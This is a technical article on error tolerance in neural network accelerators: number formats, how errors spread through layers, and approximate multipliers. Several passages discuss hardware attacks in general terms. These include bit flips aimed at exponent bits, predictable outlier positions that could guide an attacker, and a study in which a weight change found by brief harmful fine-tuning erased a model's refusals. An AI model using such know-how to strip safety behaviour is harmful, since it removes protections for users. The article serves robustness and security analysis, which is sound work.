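# Approximate and Analog Computing in Neural Network Accelerators: Noise Tolerance and Its Security Costs

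## Neural network accelerators and the kinds of error they make

A neural network accelerator is a chip, or part of one, built to run the matrix arithmetic of neural networks quickly and efficiently. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is an example. Part of this efficiency comes from arithmetic that is less exact than an ordinary processor's. Designers store numbers in fewer bits, build multipliers that return slightly wrong products, run memory at voltages where some bits fail, or replace digital logic with analog circuits that compute with currents and charges. A trained network usually still gives the same answer, largely because small errors tend to cancel or fade before they reach its output.

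This tolerance also matters for security, because an attacker who alters a chip's inputs, memory or circuitry is interfering with hardware that already makes errors in normal use. Depending on the attack, those errors can hinder the attacker, make no difference, or make the interference harder to notice. The effect also depends heavily on the kind of error the hardware makes, which depends on how it computes.

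### From weights to matrix products

A network consists of layers, and each layer consists of simple units called neurons. A neuron receives a list of numbers, the activations, from the layer before it. It multiplies each activation by a weight, a number that training has settled, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function f. For three inputs the formula, which Sze, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks*, set out in a tutorial for hardware designers, is

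y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b).

A neuron with weights 0.5, −0.25 and 2, activations 4, 2 and 1, and a bias of zero computes its total in three multiply-accumulate (MAC) steps. The running sum starts at 0, rises to 2, falls to 1.5 and ends at 3.5. The most common choice of f, ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the neuron's output is 3.5. If a faulty multiplier had returned −0.4 instead of −0.5 for the second product, the output would have been 3.6.

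A layer of m neurons with n inputs each has an m × n matrix of weights. Computing the layer means multiplying this matrix by the vector of activations, which takes m × n MACs. AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, needs 724 million MACs per image, according to Sze and colleagues. *Hardware Approximate Techniques for Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (Armeniakos, Zervakis and colleagues, 2022) reports that later image networks need tens of billions. Chips handle this load by performing many MACs in parallel. The TPU in the survey has 64,000 MAC units, and a Samsung phone processor has 6,000.

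### Where the energy goes

Each MAC reads three numbers from memory (the weight, the activation and the running sum) and writes one back. If all of these accesses went to DRAM, the large memory on separate chips beside the processor, AlexNet's 724 million MACs would require nearly 3 billion of them, which would use far more energy than the arithmetic. Lee and Bruck (2026), in *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation*, put a floating-point operation in an older 45-nanometre chip at 0.4 to 3.7 picojoules and a 64-bit DRAM access at 1,300 to 2,600. The difference is mostly due to the wires. Sending a bit means charging the capacitance of its wire, which takes an energy of ½CV², and capacitance grows with length. Smaller transistors reduce the energy of arithmetic but do little for a wire that has to leave the chip. At 7 nanometres, a 32-bit floating-point operation takes 1.31 picojoules,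 while an access to ordinary DRAM still takes about 1,300.

Those figures overstate the gap a little, since one 64-bit access delivers two 32-bit weights or eight 8-bit ones. Even so, fetching a 32-bit weight from ordinary DRAM takes about 500 times as much energy as multiplying by it. High-bandwidth memory, stacked close to the processor, reduces the ratio to between 100 and 170.

Accelerators reduce DRAM accesses by copying a weight into a small memory near the arithmetic units and using it as often as possible before fetching the next. Sze and colleagues calculate that this can cut AlexNet's DRAM accesses from 3 billion to 61 million at best. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) reports that on 65-nanometre chips, one DRAM access uses as much energy as about 200 MACs, and one access to on-chip memory as much as about 6. How well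 reuse works depends on the network. A shallow image network that fits on the chip and applies the same weights across a whole picture spends most of its energy on arithmetic.

When a language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, the chip reads in the weight matrices for each token and uses them only once before the next (Patel and Singh, 2026, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*). For a model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, that is 140 gigabytes per token. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) gives about 5 picojoules for reading a bit from DRAM and about 0.15 picojoules for a 16-bit floating-point operation. At those rates, each token takes about 5.6 joules of reading and 0.02 joules of arithmetic. Serving many users together lets them share each read of the weights, but the chip must also re-read the stored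 intermediate results of each user's conversation. Even in *Sangam* (2025), a design for language models that computes close to the memory, computation and communication together take only 5 to 20% of the energy, and data access takes the rest.

Reducing the energy used by arithmetic is still worthwhile. Armeniakos and colleagues report that DRAM takes anywhere from 30 to 80% of system energy, depending on the design, and that the MAC units draw considerable power within a small area, which heats the chip. Multiplication uses much more energy than addition. Luo and Sun (2024), in *Addition is All You Need for Energy-efficient Language Models*, quote 0.03 picojoules for adding two 8-bit integers and 0.2 for multiplying them; at 32 bits the figures are 0.1 and 3.1. Going from 8 to 32 bits therefore increases the energy for addition about 3 times and for multiplication about 15 times. An adder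 works through the columns of its two numbers once, while a multiplier forms a product for every pair of digits and then adds up the shifted rows, as in long multiplication, so its energy use grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. Shorter numbers save energy in both memory and arithmetic because the chip moves fewer bits and its multipliers shrink faster than the numbers do.

Approximate computing means accepting errors that an application can tolerate in order to reduce energy use, computation time or chip area. In digital designs, the designer usually chooses the errors. For example, a multiplier with part of its logic left out gives wrong products for certain inputs, and the same wrong products every time.

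Analog computing represents numbers as physical quantities, such as voltages, and uses the physics of the circuit to do arithmetic on them. A voltage across a conductance produces a current proportional to their product, and currents that meet in one wire add up. A crossbar, which is a grid of memory cells, performs these multiplications and additions for a whole matrix at once. Small disturbances in an analog circuit alter the result, whereas a digital gate removes them at every step by treating any voltage near the top of its range as a 1.

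### Number formats and the importance of each bit

How much harm an error does in digital hardware depends on which bit it hits, and the number format decides that.

A fixed-point number is an integer multiplied by a fixed scale. Eight bits can represent the integers from −128 to 127, so a scale of 1/128 covers the range from −1 to just under 1 in even steps of about 0.008. The number 0.5 is stored as the integer 64. Flipping its lowest bit gives 65, or about 0.508, while flipping its sign bit gives −64, or −0.5. This change of 1.0 is the largest that a single bit flip can cause in this format.

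A floating-point number works like scientific notation. The 16-bit version, FP16, has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. If the exponent bits spell the integer E and the fraction bits the integer F, the value is

± (1 + F/1024) × 2^(E − 15),

except that the standard reserves the lowest value of E for zero and very small numbers, and the highest for infinity and "not a number". The steps between neighbouring values are fine near zero and coarse far from it, which suits data of widely varying size. It also makes the bits extremely unequal. For 0.5, E is 14 (01110 in binary) and F is 0, and single flips have these effects:

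| Bit flipped in 0.5 (FP16) | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 0.00195 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50049 |

Flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.5 in FP16 changes it about 67 million times as much as flipping the lowest fraction bit, which changes it by only about 0.0005. Every FP16 number between about 0.00006 and 1 in size has a 0 in its highest exponent bit, and flipping that bit to 1 multiplies the number by 65,536. Most trained weights lie in this range. In bfloat16, which has eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits, the same flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

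Fixed point limits the damage from a flipped bit but is poor at representing numbers of very different sizes. Patel and Singh report that in language models above roughly 6.7 billion parameters, a few channels carry activations around a hundred times larger than typical ones. An 8-bit scale that covers these outliers puts a typical activation only about one step from zero, so rounding loses most of its information. Partly for this reason, current accelerators support several formats, from bfloat16 and FP16 through 8-bit floating point down to 8-bit and 4-bit integers, often with a separate scale for each channel or small group of weights.

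The running sum usually has more bits than the numbers that go into it. Two 8-bit factors give a 16-bit product, and Sze and colleagues estimate that adding up a long row of products without loss takes another 10 to 16 bits. A chip with 8-bit weights may therefore hold its sums in about 32 bits, so an error in the upper bits of a sum can be far larger than any single weight.

### Four contrasts between errors

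"Noise" is an imprecise term for these errors, and a network that tolerates one kind may fail badly under another. Four contrasts distinguish most kinds of error.

Some errors in an accelerator are fixed, and others change with each use. An approximate multiplier that returns 35 for 6 × 6 does so every time. Analog cells have both kinds of error: writing a weight leaves a lasting inaccuracy, called programming noise, and each later use adds a new disturbance, called read noise. Engineers can measure a fixed error and correct for it, or retrain the network around it, but they may have to do this for each chip if the error varies between chips. Averaging repeated runs reduces only the errors that change with each use. If those errors are independent, averaging a hundred runs cuts them to a tenth but takes a hundred times as much computation. An attacker with access to the chip can also learn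 a fixed error, but nobody can know in advance the value of an error that changes with each use.

Errors may be centred on zero or biased to one side. Rounding to the nearest step goes up about as often as down, while cutting off the low bits always goes down. The difference grows as products are added. If a thousand products are each 0.01 too small, their sum is too small by 10, whereas a thousand errors of 0.01 with random signs typically leave it off by about 0.3.

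Errors also differ in whether they are small and widespread or large and confined to a few weights. Rounding changes nearly every weight, but none by more than half a step. A failing memory cell leaves nearly all weights intact but may turn one of them into 32,768. The mean error doesn't distinguish these cases. Over a million weights, that one flip produces about the same mean error as an error of 0.03 in every weight, but there is no reason to expect the two to affect the network in the same way.

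Finally, an error may be random or chosen by an adversary. An error is random here if its size and location do not depend on what would harm the network most, so the faulty multiplier above counts as random even though it never varies. A worst-case error is also limited in size, but somebody has picked it to do the most damage. The physical event can be the same in both cases. A memory cell that fails at low voltage and a cell that an attacker flips on purpose (a bit-flip attack) both leave one wrong bit. A model with 8 billion weights in 16-bit floating point has 128 billion bits, and a random flip hits a highest exponent bit one time in sixteen, in a weight that may hardly matter. An attacker with enough control can hit such a bit every time and choose the weight as well. Tests with random errors, which are by far the most common kind, therefore cannot by themselves establish how a network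 will fare against chosen errors.

### Early history

Inexact hardware for neural networks is about as old as neural network hardware itself. In 1960 Bernard Widrow and his student Ted Hoff at Stanford built ADALINE, a single artificial neuron that computed a weighted sum and applied a threshold to it (Widrow and Lehr, 1990, *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*). Its weights were at first set by knobs on variable resistors and later stored in memistors, electrochemical cells whose resistance changed as a current plated copper inside them. Widrow's group tried such neurons on speech recognition, weather forecasting and control, then turned to signal processing after failing to find a way to train several adaptive layers. Memistors were incompatible with integrated-circuit manufacturing, and solid-state electronics replaced them. Analog networks returned with Carver Mead's book *Analog VLSI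 and Neural Systems* in 1989 and Intel's ETANN chip in the 1990s. In the 2010s, researchers in approximate computing began using neural networks to run ordinary programs inexactly. *Neural Acceleration for General-Purpose Approximate Programs* (Esmaeilzadeh, Sampson and colleagues, 2012) describes a system in which the programmer marks a function that can tolerate some error, such as the edge detector in an image program. A compiler then trains a small network to imitate the function, and a dedicated accelerator runs the network in its place. Programs ran 2.3 times as fast on average and used a third of the energy, and lost at most 9.6% in quality. St. Amant, Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues (2014), in *General-Purpose Code Acceleration with Limited-Precision Analog Computation*, evaluated a version with analog neurons. The usable range of voltages and currents limited each neuron to eight inputs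 of eight bits, and they trained their networks with those limits built in. The speedup rose to 3.7 times and the energy saving to 6.3 times, and the quality loss stayed below 10% on all but one benchmark.

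## How errors spread, cancel and grow inside a network

A language model with 8 billion weights typically sums 4,096 or more products in each dot product, and approximate hardware may compute each product slightly wrong. Some of these errors cancel within the sum. Later layers shrink or enlarge the remaining error, and the network's final answer changes only if the error that reaches the output is large enough.

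### The error of one dot product

Suppose that a neuron adds up n products and that the hardware returns each of them with an error e. The total is then off by the sum of the errors:

E = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ.

Let each error have mean μ and standard deviation σ. A mean other than zero is a bias (unrelated to the constant of the same name that a neuron adds to its total). Means add, so E has mean nμ. If the errors are independent, their variances add too, which gives E a variance of nσ² and a standard deviation of σ√n. Alahakoon, Saadat and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Multiplier Induced Error Propagation in Deep Neural Networks*, combine the two into a mean square error:

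mean of E² = nσ² + n²μ².

In a sum of n = 4,096 products, a bias of μ = 0.001 per product shifts the total by 4.1. Random errors with a standard deviation of σ = 0.01, ten times the bias, typically shift it by only 0.64, because their combined effect grows with √n, which is 64 here. The two effects are equal when μ = σ/√n, so in a sum of this length the bias outweighs the random errors once it exceeds σ/64.

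Independence is a strong assumption. If every pair of errors has a correlation r, the variance of the total error becomes nσ²(1 + (n − 1)r). A correlation of just 0.01 raises the typical error from 0.64 to 4.1, as large as the error from the bias. Some correlation is likely, since an approximate multiplier repeats its error whenever it multiplies the same pair of numbers.

To test the formula, Alahakoon and colleagues added errors with adjustable mean and spread to every multiplication in three image classifiers (ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50). Over the range they tried, the share of images whose correct label was among the network's top five guesses fell from the high 80s to below 10%. The predicted mean square error, summed over all layers, had a rank correlation of −0.86 with accuracy, where −1 would mean that higher predicted error always went with lower accuracy. Bias dominates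 only in multipliers where it exceeds σ/√n, so their conclusion that it dominates in networks of realistic size is too general. In the multiplier they tested on a programmable chip, bias accounted for less than 1% of the error their formula predicts.

### When averaging helps

People often attribute neural networks' tolerance of errors to averaging, because most of the errors in thousands of products cancel when the products are summed. The effect of the remaining error depends on how large it is relative to the sum, and the size of the sum depends on the signs of the products.

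Suppose a network adds 4,096 products of size 0.05, each with an independent error of standard deviation 0.01. Each product is typically off by 20%, and the sum by 0.64. If all the products are positive, they add up to 205, so averaging reduces the relative error to 0.3%. If their signs are random, the total, like the error, grows only as √n. It is typically about 3.2, so the relative error is still 20%, the same as for a single product. A bias of 0.001 in every product shifts the sum by 4.1, which is 2% of the total in the first case and more than the typical total in the second.

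Real dot products lie between these extremes. El arar, Filip and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference*, measure where a given sum lies by its condition number,

κ = (|p₁| + |p₂| + … + |pₙ|) / |p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ|,

where the p's are the products. It is 1 when all the products have the same sign, and about 64 in the example with random signs. If each product has a relative error of at most δ, the sum has a relative error of at most κδ. For independent errors and products of similar size, the typical figure is κδ/√n, so averaging helps as long as κ is well below √n.

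In small networks that classify images of digits and clothing, El arar and colleagues found that κ varies widely from neuron to neuron within a layer. Their algorithm therefore computes every sum in 8-bit floating point, estimates κ from the result, and recomputes only the sums with a large κ in 16 bits. In many cases this was considerably more accurate than using 8 bits throughout and took considerably less computation than using 16 bits throughout.

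A large κ is not always harmful. A sum whose terms almost cancel has poor relative accuracy, but it is also small, so its error may hardly matter beside the layer's larger outputs. For the network as a whole, the more useful measure is the length of a layer's error vector divided by the length of its output vector.

### Outliers in language models

Averaging also fails when a few terms dominate the sum. If each weight has an independent error with standard deviation s, the error of the dot product has variance s²(x₁² + … + xₙ²), where the x's are the activations. If 4,095 activations have size 1 and one has size 1,000, the large one contributes 99.6% of the variance, so the error of the sum is almost entirely the error of one weight multiplied by 1,000.

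The outlier activations of language models are terms of this kind. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 5,000 text samples through 27 versions of openly released models and recorded each model's largest activation. The maxima ranged from 122 in Qwen3.5-0.8B to about 696,000 in Gemma 3 27B. The Gemma maximum is more than ten times the largest number that FP16 can represent. An 8-bit integer scale wide enough for it would have steps of about 5,500, while the median activation of the same token is 31. In their tests, models with larger maxima had larger 8-bit rounding errors.

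A model's size does not reliably predict how large its outliers are. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their blocks ("experts") for each token, had maximum values 14 to 23 times lower than ordinary models of similar size. The released models compared differ in many other ways, so the cause may be another difference in how their developers trained them.

The largest outliers occur in particular channels and on tokens that receive a disproportionate share of the model's attention, as *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes. Their positions are therefore partly predictable, which can help a designer protect them and could help an attacker choose which weights to change.

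One remedy is to spread an outlier over all the channels before rounding. Jokar (2026), in *Transforms for LLM Quantization*, surveys 43 methods that do this or something similar. Many multiply the activations by a rotation matrix R and the weights by its inverse, which leaves the product unchanged:

Wx = (WR⁻¹)(Rx).

Among 4,096 channels, the largest value can be up to √4,096 = 64 times the root mean square. A random rotation typically reduces this ratio to about √(2 ln 4,096), or 4. The rounding step the channels share can then be up to 16 times finer, equivalent to adding four bits of precision.

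Analog memory has a similar problem with large weights. According to a noise model in *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026), even a weight near zero receives programming noise of about 1.4% of the largest weight in its column, so one large weight makes all the others in the column less accurate.

### From layer to layer

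Each layer's error carries into the input of the next layer, which adds its own. If each of 32 layers adds an independent error of 1% and passes on earlier errors at an unchanged relative size, the total reaches 1% × √32, or 5.7%. If each layer instead reduces earlier errors to 70% of their relative size, the total levels off at 1.4%. If each layer enlarges them by a tenth, the total reaches 46%. A deep network's tolerance therefore depends heavily on whether a typical layer shrinks or enlarges errors.

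*Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2018) provides the main theory of why trained layers shrink errors relative to the signal. A weight matrix stretches some directions of its input much more than others. Random noise spreads evenly over all directions, while a trained network's signals tend to lie along the strongly stretched ones.

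For example, imagine a layer with 1,000 inputs that stretches ten directions by a factor of 10 and leaves the length of the other 990 unchanged. A signal that lies within the ten strong directions comes out 10 times as long. The noise has only a hundredth of its energy (its squared length) in those directions, and its energy grows by

(10 × 10² + 990 × 1²) / 1,000 = 1.99,

so its length grows by a factor of about 1.4. Noise that was 10% as long as the signal before the layer is 1.4% as long after it.

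Arora and colleagues define the noise sensitivity of a matrix M at an input x as the expected squared error of the output, relative to the output's own squared length, when the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation equal to the length of x. For Gaussian noise this is exactly

‖M‖²_F ‖x‖² / ‖Mx‖²,

where ‖M‖²_F is the sum of the squares of all the matrix's entries and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The sensitivity is low when Mx is long, in other words when the layer responds strongly to that particular input.

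They tested this on VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier. When they added noise with 10% of the signal's length to one layer's input, the noise shrank rapidly relative to the signal over later layers. The trained network's layers, especially the upper ones, were much less sensitive to noise than the same layers with random weights. They also trained AlexNet on images with randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorize, and this network was more sensitive to noise than one trained on the correct labels.

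These comparisons are strong evidence that averaging alone does not explain noise tolerance. A network with random weights adds up just as many products, but its signal is not specially aligned with the weights, so signal and noise grow by the same factor. Most of the advantage comes from training on data with real regularities.

The argument depends on the noise being spread evenly across directions. Noise in the strong directions grows as fast as the signal. An attacker can target those directions, and a fixed hardware error may also happen to lie mostly in them.

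Activation functions give only limited protection against errors. ReLU never enlarges an error, and it removes errors where a neuron's weighted sum is well below zero. But when about half the neurons are off, it removes roughly half the energy of both the signal and the noise, so their ratio stays about the same. Functions that level off protect better against rare large errors. Tanh, for example, limits every output to between −1 and 1, whereas ReLU passes on an activation of 32,768 unchanged.

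The attention layers of a language model can respond abruptly to noise. They compute weighted averages over tokens, and sometimes nearly all the weight falls on one token. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) analyses an attention layer with random weights in which this happens. The output error grows gradually with the input error until the noise shifts the selection to another token, after which the output is unrelated to the correct one.

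Normalization can cancel some errors completely. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's values and divides by their standard deviation. If it directly follows a matrix product whose multipliers return every product 2% too small, the output is the same as with exact multipliers. Layer normalization also removes a shift that is the same for every neuron, such as the 4.1 above. RMS normalization, which many current language models use instead, divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean, so it removes the scaling error but not the shift.

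However, normalization can also spread a large error. If a flipped bit changes one of 4,096 activations of size 1 to 32,768, the root mean square rises from 1 to 512, and RMS normalization shrinks all the other activations to 1/512 of their proper size.

### Decision margins and redundancy

An image classifier chooses the label with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the second highest, and the label stays the same as long as every score is off by less than half the margin. If the top two scores are 7.1 and 4.0, the margin is 3.1, so errors of up to 1.5 in each score don't change the label.

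Arora and colleagues illustrate the link between margins and noise with a linear classifier that outputs the sign of w·x, where w and x both have length 1. Adding independent noise of standard deviation σ to each weight changes w·x by an amount with the same standard deviation, however many weights there are. If σ is 0.02 and w·x is 0.1, the noise must reach five standard deviations to change the output. If w·x is only 0.01, the output is wrong about 31% of the time. Average accuracy can therefore stay high while the classifier becomes unreliable on inputs close to the decision boundary.

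Redundancy also reduces error. If k neurons carry the same information and have independent errors, the next layer can average them, which reduces the relative error by a factor of √k. Arora and colleagues roughly estimate that several later layers of VGG-19 use only 1 to 3% of their parameters effectively, while some early layers have no spare capacity. Designers who remove redundant neurons to save energy also lose this reduction in error.

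### Random and worst-case errors

So far the errors have mostly been random. To compare them with errors that somebody has chosen, it helps to look at the loss, the number that training minimizes and that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Let w be the list of all N trained weights and d the list of their errors. For small errors,

L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + g·d + ½ dᵀHd.

Here g is the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. H is the Hessian, an N × N matrix that describes the curvature of the loss. Its entry in row i and column j is the second derivative ∂²L/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ. At a minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero, so only the last term matters.

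If the errors are independent, with mean zero and variance s², then the products dᵢdⱼ of different errors average to zero and each dᵢ² averages to s². The expected rise in loss is therefore

½ s² (H₁₁ + H₂₂ + … + H_NN) = ½ s² tr(H).

The sum of the diagonal entries of the Hessian H is its trace. The trace also equals the sum of H's eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along N perpendicular directions.

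A worst-case error with the same squared length, Ns², lies entirely along the direction with the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, and raises the loss by ½Ns²λ_max. The ratio of this increase to the average increase from random error is λ_max divided by the average eigenvalue. This ratio is very large if a few directions are steeply curved and the rest are nearly flat. *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (2026) likewise distinguishes the trace, which measures the effect of random perturbations, from the largest eigenvalue, which measures the worst case.

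Suppose a linear output has 10,000 inputs, all equal to 1, and every weight changes by 0.01, either up or down. If the signs are random, the output typically moves by 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. If all the weights change in the same direction, it moves by 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. The worst case therefore moves the output 100 times as far as a typical random change, and raises a squared-error loss that starts at zero 10,000 times as much. When all the inputs are positive, a constant bias in the weights produces exactly this worst case. Adversarial inputs get much of their power in the same way, from small changes to the inputs that all push the output in the same direction.

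Random testing is extremely unlikely to find such directions. In this example, fewer than one in 10²² random errors of the same total size would cause at least a tenth of the worst-case harm.

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared random and worst-case weight changes in three language models with 7 to 8 billion weights. When they added Gaussian noise to all the weights, scores for knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusal of harmful requests stayed the same up to a certain noise level, then collapsed. The flat region, which they call a basin, was wider in larger models. They then searched for the most harmful change of the same total size. In that direction, every score collapsed at the smallest step they tried, so the gap between random and worst-case tolerance is clearly large, but the experiment gives no exact ratio.

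For one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, they established with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions leave its refusals intact at a noise level of 0.01 per weight. This guarantee is useful to a chip designer but doesn't protect against an attacker, who needs only one of the remaining directions. Moving the weights in a direction found by ten steps of training on harmful examples destroyed the model's refusals but left its other scores intact.

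The flat basin partly reflects how the models were scored. Answers were marked right or wrong, but the probabilities that the models assigned to text changed smoothly. Inside the basin, the models often worded their answers differently but reached the same result. Hardware error can therefore change a model's outputs noticeably before its benchmark scores fall.

The expansion of the loss also describes only small errors, so it cannot predict where a basin ends. Large models rarely stop training at an exact minimum, so the gradient g is rarely zero. This makes little difference for random errors with mean zero, because g·d still averages to zero, but an attacker can choose errors that follow the gradient. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer optimizes a different loss, and the trained weights are not a minimum of that loss.

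Researchers have only recently measured the Hessian of large models directly. Most studies of its largest eigenvalue used networks of around 10 million weights, according to *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026). In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) estimated the distribution of eigenvalues in models with up to 100 billion weights. They also found that the common shortcut of treating each layer's curvature separately can be badly wrong, even in medium-sized language models. This matters most for errors that are correlated across layers, since the expected effect of independent errors depends only on the diagonal of H.

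Training can favor weights around which the loss is flat. *Joint Design of Training and Hardware* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2018) did this for approximate digital hardware by adding a sensitivity penalty to the loss. The penalty multiplies the absolute value of each weight by the absolute value of its effect on the outputs and sums the products, so the contributions of sensitive weights cannot cancel out.

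### One margin for all errors

A chip rarely has just one source of error. It may round its weights, use approximate multipliers and run its memory at a low voltage, all at once. If the sources are independent and have mean zero, their variances add:

s² = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

Suppose a network can tolerate a random error of 5 units at its output. If rounding causes an error of 3 units, there is room for another source of √(25 − 9) = 4 units, rather than 2, because the squares of independent random errors add. Approximate multipliers that cause a further 3 units leave room for about 2.6. The rounding therefore reduces the remaining tolerance by 1 unit, while the multipliers reduce it by about 1.4, even though both cause the same error. Testing each technique alone will therefore overstate how much of each a chip can use when it combines them.

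Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, derive a version of this rule for language models from the same expansion of the loss. They measure performance by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens among which the model is choosing. Rounding the weights raises it by about

α₁t₁² + α₂t₂² + … + α_Lt_L²,

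where t is a layer's error relative to the size of its weights, and α is a constant that describes how sensitive the model is to errors in that layer. The constants do not depend on the method of rounding. In Llama 3.1 8B, the formula predicted the measured perplexity well for weights of 3 to 8 bits and failed below that, where the errors are too large for the approximation.

Removing one bit doubles the rounding step and so quadruples the squared error. By this rule, 4-bit weights use up 256 times as much of the margin as 8-bit weights. Designers can also use the rule to give more bits to the layers with large constants and fewer to the rest. Malinovskii and colleagues found that this consistently improved accuracy at a given model size.

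Biases add directly, rather than through their variances. Two biases of 3 units in the same direction make 6 units, which would exceed the tolerance of 5. An attacker's changes also add directly to any existing bias.

Ordinary noise can also make an attacker's change more effective. Suppose that an error of 5 units in one direction would change a decision, and that the hardware adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The noise alone changes the decision about once in 3.5 million runs. An attacker who shifts the output by 3 units in that direction would not change the decision on exact hardware. On the noisy chip, the same shift leaves a margin of only 2 units, and the decision changes about once in 44 runs.

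## Approximate multipliers and low-precision arithmetic

Rounding and approximate multipliers both introduce errors, and a neural network can tolerate only a limited amount of error in total, so a designer has to decide how much to allow from each. Researchers have studied approximate multipliers for neural networks for more than a decade and have published hundreds of designs, but commercial accelerators save energy mainly by using numbers with fewer bits and multiplying them exactly.

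### How a multiplier works

A digital multiplier does long multiplication in binary. For 5 × 6, or 101 × 110, the working is:

```
    101
  × 110
  -----
    000
   101
  101
  -----
  11110
```

When 101 is multiplied by 110 in binary long multiplication, each row is either zero or a copy of 101, shifted to match one digit of 110. The digits in these rows are the partial products. Each is the product of one bit from each number, so one AND gate can compute it. An 8-bit multiplier has 64 partial products in 15 columns.

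The gates form all the partial products at once. Adding them takes longer, because a column can produce a carry that affects every column to its left. *FAME* (Saha, Amirafshar and colleagues, 2026) identifies this accumulation as the most complex stage of the circuit. Most approximate designs therefore simplify or avoid it.

### Leaving out columns and carries

The simplest method, truncation, removes the rightmost columns of partial products. *Gradient Estimation Methods of Approximate Multipliers for High-Accuracy Retraining of Deep Learning* (Meng, Burleson and De Micheli, 2025) describes a 7-bit multiplier that omits the rightmost six of its 13 columns, and with them 21 of the 49 partial products. This reduces its power from 15.7 to 9.0 microwatts. The multiplier returns 9,984 for 100 × 100, close to the correct 10,000, but 0 for 5 × 6, because the nonzero partial products of such small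 numbers all lie in the omitted columns.

The truncated result is never too large, and it is at most 321 too small. With random inputs, each partial product is 1 a quarter of the time, so the result is too small by a quarter of 321, or about 80, on average.

Other designs keep all the columns but add them up less accurately. A 4:2 compressor is a small circuit that adds four bits from the same column. Their sum ranges from 0 to 4, and writing 4 takes three binary digits. *Low Power Approximate Multiplier Architecture for Deep Neural Networks* (Jaswal, Krishna and Srinivasu, 2025) describes an approximate compressor with only two output bits, so it returns 3 when all four input bits are 1. If the numbers being multiplied are random, this happens 1 time in 256. The exact compressor uses more than three times as much energy.

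An 8-bit multiplier built from these compressors gives a wrong product for 7% of input pairs, and its average relative error is only 0.1%. Even so, the accuracy of LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, fell from 98.2% to 96.5% on a test set of 500 images. Jaswal and colleagues report a 30% energy saving over the best earlier approximate design they compared, but they give no figure for an exact multiplier.

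An approximate adder can also omit carries. In 20 of the multipliers that Saha and colleagues tested, OR gates replace the adders in the low columns. An OR gate returns 1 for 1 + 1, which is 1 too small. But without carries, these columns can be computed at the same time, so the circuit is faster as well as smaller.

### Mitchell's logarithmic method

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. In 1962, John Mitchell published a way to do this in binary without a table of logarithms. It writes each number as a power of two times a number between 1 and 2:

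5 = 2² × 1.25 and 6 = 2² × 1.5.

The exact base-2 logarithm of 5 is 2 + log₂ 1.25, or about 2.32. Mitchell's method replaces log₂(1 + a) with a, which gives 2.25. For 6 it gives 2.5 instead of 2.58. The sum is 4.75, and the same shortcut in reverse turns it into

2⁴ × 1.75 = 28,

instead of 30.

The circuit needs very little logic for this. The position of the leading 1 in 101 gives the 2, and the remaining digits, 01, are already 0.25 when read as a binary fraction. The other steps need only an adder and some shifting.

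The missing 2 has a simple explanation. The exact product of the two fractional parts is

(1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab,

and the method leaves out the term ab. Here ab is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, and 2⁴ × 0.125 = 2. If a + b is 1 or more, the shortfall is (1 − a)(1 − b) instead, which is never negative either. Mitchell's products are therefore never too large. The worst case is a = b = 0.5, as in 3 × 3, where the method gives 8 instead of 9 and so is 11% too low. Armeniakos and colleagues describe a later design that adds a constant to each result to bring the average error close to zero.

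### Measuring the error

Three averages over N pairs of inputs are common:

mean error = (1/N) Σ (approximate − exact)

mean absolute error = (1/N) Σ |approximate − exact|

mean relative error = (1/N) Σ |approximate − exact| / |exact|

The first keeps the sign of each error and so measures bias. The other two discard it. The following table compares Mitchell's method with an imaginary multiplier that has errors of the same size:

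| Product | Exact | Mitchell | Imaginary multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 6 | 30 | 28 | 32 |
| 3 × 3 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 × 5 | 25 | 24 | 24 |
| 4 × 7 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Sum | 92 | 88 | 92 |

Both multipliers have a mean absolute error of 1 and a mean relative error of 5.4%. But Mitchell's has a mean error of −1, so its sum is 4 too small, while the other multiplier's sum is correct. The gap becomes very large in a long dot product, because the total bias grows in proportion to the number of products, while the total of independent zero-mean errors typically grows only with the square root of that number.

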